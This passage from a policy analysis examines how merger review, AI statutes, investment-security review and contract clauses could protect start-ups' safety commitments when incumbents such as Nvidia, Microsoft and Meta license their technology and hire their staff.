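Nvidia's deal with Poolside shows why the wording of a review rule matters. A rule about founders leaving would not cover it, because Poolside's founders are staying. Poolside's chief executive said fewer than 115 engineers and researchers had worked on its model, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* (2026). If nearly all of Nvidia's 109 job offers went to those people, it sought almost the whole technical team. A rule limited to model weights might not cover the deal either, since Nvidia licensed the system for making models and Poolside had already released its own model openly.

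A short notice period might not delay a deal much. If Microsoft and Inflection had given 21 days' notice when they signed their letter of intent on March 1, 2024, the period would have ended three days after Microsoft announced the hires. A regulator may not be able to study a model in 21 days, but it would have time to ask who will run the start-up's tests.

Notice alone isn't a remedy, so the statute could also require the incumbent either to apply the start-up's safety framework to the licensed model or to explain publicly why its own is at least as strict. Outsiders would then have something specific to check. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated California's law by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

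The computing thresholds would limit the reach of a notice rule more than its wording would. Inflection fell below the threshold that California and New York use, and Groq and Scale AI don't develop frontier models. Lowering the threshold would cover more start-ups, including some too small to maintain a compliance team.

### Investment-security review and Manus

Governments also review investments that could threaten national security. China used this power to undo Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The deal was a full acquisition, not a license-and-hire deal, but it shows that a review can reverse a completed deal.

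Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022, moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Crellin (2026) reports in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that on April 27, 2026, China's economic planning agency issued a one-sentence order banning foreign investment in Manus and requiring the companies to withdraw from the deal. The lawyer Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes the order as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under security rules from 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the agency chose these rules over antitrust law and export controls.

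Meta and Manus complied. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). In August, Manus told users it would delete some of the data they had generated since the acquisition (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By early September, Manus was independent again under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

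China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus four months after it closed, even though Manus had moved abroad. A license-and-hire deal would be harder to reverse, because Meta could hand back a company with its founders and product, whereas Microsoft had separate employment contracts with the people from Inflection. There is also no sign that China considered how Manus tested its product or whether Meta would keep its promises. A security review can restore a start-up's independence without protecting its safety commitments.

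The American equivalent, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, reviews foreign investors, so it would have no role when Microsoft or Nvidia makes a deal with another American company. A 2017 bill to strengthen the committee would have covered almost any arrangement in which a US company gave a foreign firm critical technology together with the support to use it. That comes close to describing a license-and-hire deal, but Congress dropped the clause before passing the law in 2018.

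British law fits better because the National Security and Investment Act 2021 applies to domestic and foreign buyers and covers intellectual property as well as companies. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act can also cover technology held abroad if its owner uses it to supply goods or services to people in the UK, so ministers could perhaps have examined Microsoft's license from Inflection, whose chatbot had British users.

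The act lets ministers attach conditions to a deal only to address a risk to national security. Such conditions might cover a commitment to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, but probably not a promise to protect children from a manipulative chatbot. The government also publishes little about its reasons, so the public might not learn whether a safety commitment survived the deal.

Poolside could come under review in France. According to 杨 in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, the company has an office in Paris and focuses on software for governments and defense. French rules cover foreign buyers that take over part of a French company's line of business, but it is uncertain whether hiring a team and licensing its software would count.

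### Contract clauses against these deals

A start-up and its investors can agree in advance on what happens if an incumbent proposes a license-and-hire deal. Hutchinson suggests four protections for investors.

The first is a higher payout preference. When a start-up is sold, venture investors usually have the right to recover their investment before other shareholders receive anything. If they invested $200 million and a license fee leaves $300 million to distribute, the usual preference gives them the first $200 million, while a preference of twice their investment gives them all $300 million. The preference may not apply unless the contract defines a license-and-hire deal as a "Deemed Liquidation Event".

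A trigger-sale clause would let investors start an auction when an incumbent proposes a deal that would pay them less than an agreed return. Another buyer might offer more for the whole company.

Investors could also ask for a veto. Existing vetoes usually cover mergers and sales, so a new one would have to cover any transaction with the economic or operational effect of a sale. Hutchinson says such broad vetoes are unusual.

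The fourth idea comes from Hollywood, where agents find work for actors in return for a share of their earnings. AI investors could take a share of a founder's future income, on the theory that they were really investing in the person.

Hutchinson wrote these clauses to protect money. The idea that they could be adapted to protect a mission is an inference, and no start-up in the main deals is known to have tried this.

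The veto is the easiest to adapt. A nonprofit or an independent trustee could have the power to refuse any license, waiver of legal claims or sale of shares that accompanied a mass hire unless the incumbent accepted certain safety terms. It couldn't stop anyone from resigning, but the incumbent would have a reason to negotiate because it would want the legal protection of the license and waiver. OpenAI's nonprofit already has a right to approve sales of material assets. Extending that right to these transactions would close much of the gap in the California memorandum.

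The payout preference could be adapted to fund safety testing. A contract might reserve 2% of any license fee for independent tests of the licensed technology, which would have been $120 million in Poolside's case. Evaluators would still need access to the model, which the funding alone would not provide.

An auction is harder to adapt to protect safety commitments. A rule could require a board to look for a licensee that accepts the start-up's commitments before it signs with one that doesn't. But the incumbent mostly wants the staff, who can choose where to work, and a bidder that accepts the commitments gains little if they refuse to join it.

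The least useful protection would be a promise by founders to pay a share of their income into a safety fund if they joined an incumbent that rejected the start-up's commitments. California voids most contracts that restrain people from working in their profession, and a court might treat a large payment as such a restraint.

Investors receive the license fee, so they have little reason to demand any of these mission clauses. Founders could adopt them to persuade early employees that the mission is serious. Large customers could also ask for them. Federal contracts often name key personnel whom a contractor can't replace without the agency's consent. A similar term in Scale AI's agreement to evaluate models, along with a conflict-of-interest rule, could have let the government reconsider the company's role when Scale's research director left for Meta.

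### What a remedy should require

An order requiring the incumbent to adopt every promise the start-up made would often achieve little. A promise of "continuous testing" doesn't specify which tests to run or what result should delay a release. The incumbent may also have a stricter rule of its own. A better order would list the commitments specific enough to check and require the incumbent to follow the stricter rule wherever the two companies' policies differ.

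The order would also have to define which models it covers. An order covering only the licensed model could be out of date within a year, while one covering everything the new employees worked on could extend to most of the incumbent's products. A reasonable compromise might be to cover the licensed model, any model built from it, and any new model whose development the former team leads within two years.

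Continued access for outside evaluators is probably the most useful remedy. If an evaluator had 30 days with each of the start-up's models before release, the incumbent could grant the same period for the models the order covers, and outsiders could easily tell whether it had. The evaluator would need the right to enforce this term on its own and to publish its main findings. The incumbent's employees would need protection when they answered the evaluator's questions.

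Conditions in the license can protect a safety commitment without a regulator, but the licensor that should enforce them may depend on the incumbent. Groq raised money at a valuation of $3.5 billion in August 2026, and Nvidia took part, according to The Next Web. Groq would have reason to hesitate before suing an investor that had also paid it billions of dollars. The license should therefore name someone else who can enforce the safety terms. It should also set a fixed payment for each breach, because ending the license is so drastic that threatening it over a small violation wouldn't be credible.

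Undoing the deal is usually a poor remedy for a broken safety commitment because it could return an expensive model to a company with no money and no safety staff. It makes more sense if the incumbent refuses to accept any conditions and the team hasn't yet moved.

### Costs to workers and start-ups

Any rule that makes it harder to hire a team also makes it harder for the team to leave. A rule based only on the number of people leaving might have applied to Anthropic's founders when they left OpenAI. Limiting the rule to cases where the new employer also pays the old one would exempt departures like theirs. Incumbents could then avoid the rule by dropping the license, but they would lose the legal protection the license provides.

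Safety duties should also pass with the technology to the company that receives it, not with individual workers. If hiring a safety researcher meant taking on the old employer's commitments, incumbents would have a reason to hire everyone except the safety team.

Delay can harm start-ups that are running out of money. According to The Next Web, Poolside told its investors that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, but it failed to close the round in time and lost the cluster. A review of several months might leave such a company with no deal and no staff, since employees can resign while they wait. Investors who expect such delays will pay less for shares, which would hurt careful start-ups as well as careless ones.

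A short notice period with conditions that take effect after closing would be much less burdensome than a ban or a long wait, but it would also stop fewer bad deals. That tradeoff seems acceptable while there is so little evidence that the deals have made AI less safe. A legislature could lengthen the period if the notices showed that incumbents were routinely dropping commitments.

The table applies each review to five deals. The rows on a notice rule and mission clauses are hypothetical, since neither existed when the companies signed.

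| Review | Inflection | Character.AI | Scale AI | Groq | Poolside | Could it consider safety and impose a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger control | UK reviewed and cleared it | US inquiry, no known result | Possible, since Meta bought 49% | US investigation, no known result | Possible | Safety only as product quality; remedy only for lost competition |
| Attorneys general, powers over nonprofits | No | No | No | No | No | Yes to both, but only for nonprofits and companies they control |
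| Attorneys general, laws on business conduct | If it misled the public | Yes; Kentucky has sued | If it misled customers | If it misled customers | If it misled the public | Yes to both, but usually after the conduct |
| AI statute with a notice rule | Only with a lower computing threshold | Probably only with a lower threshold | Only if it covered evaluators | No; it designs chips | Only if its training passed the threshold | Yes; the legislature would choose the remedy |
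| Investment-security review | Not in the US; perhaps in the UK | Not in the US; perhaps in the UK | Not in the US; perhaps in the UK | Not in the US; perhaps in the UK | Not in the US; perhaps in France | Only risks to national security; conditions or a ban |
| Mission clauses in contracts | A veto over the license and waiver | A veto over the license | A veto over the share sale, or a conflict rule for its evaluator role | Possible, but few public commitments to protect | Safety terms in the license, with the founders still there to enforce them | Yes to both, if the parties wrote the terms beforehand |
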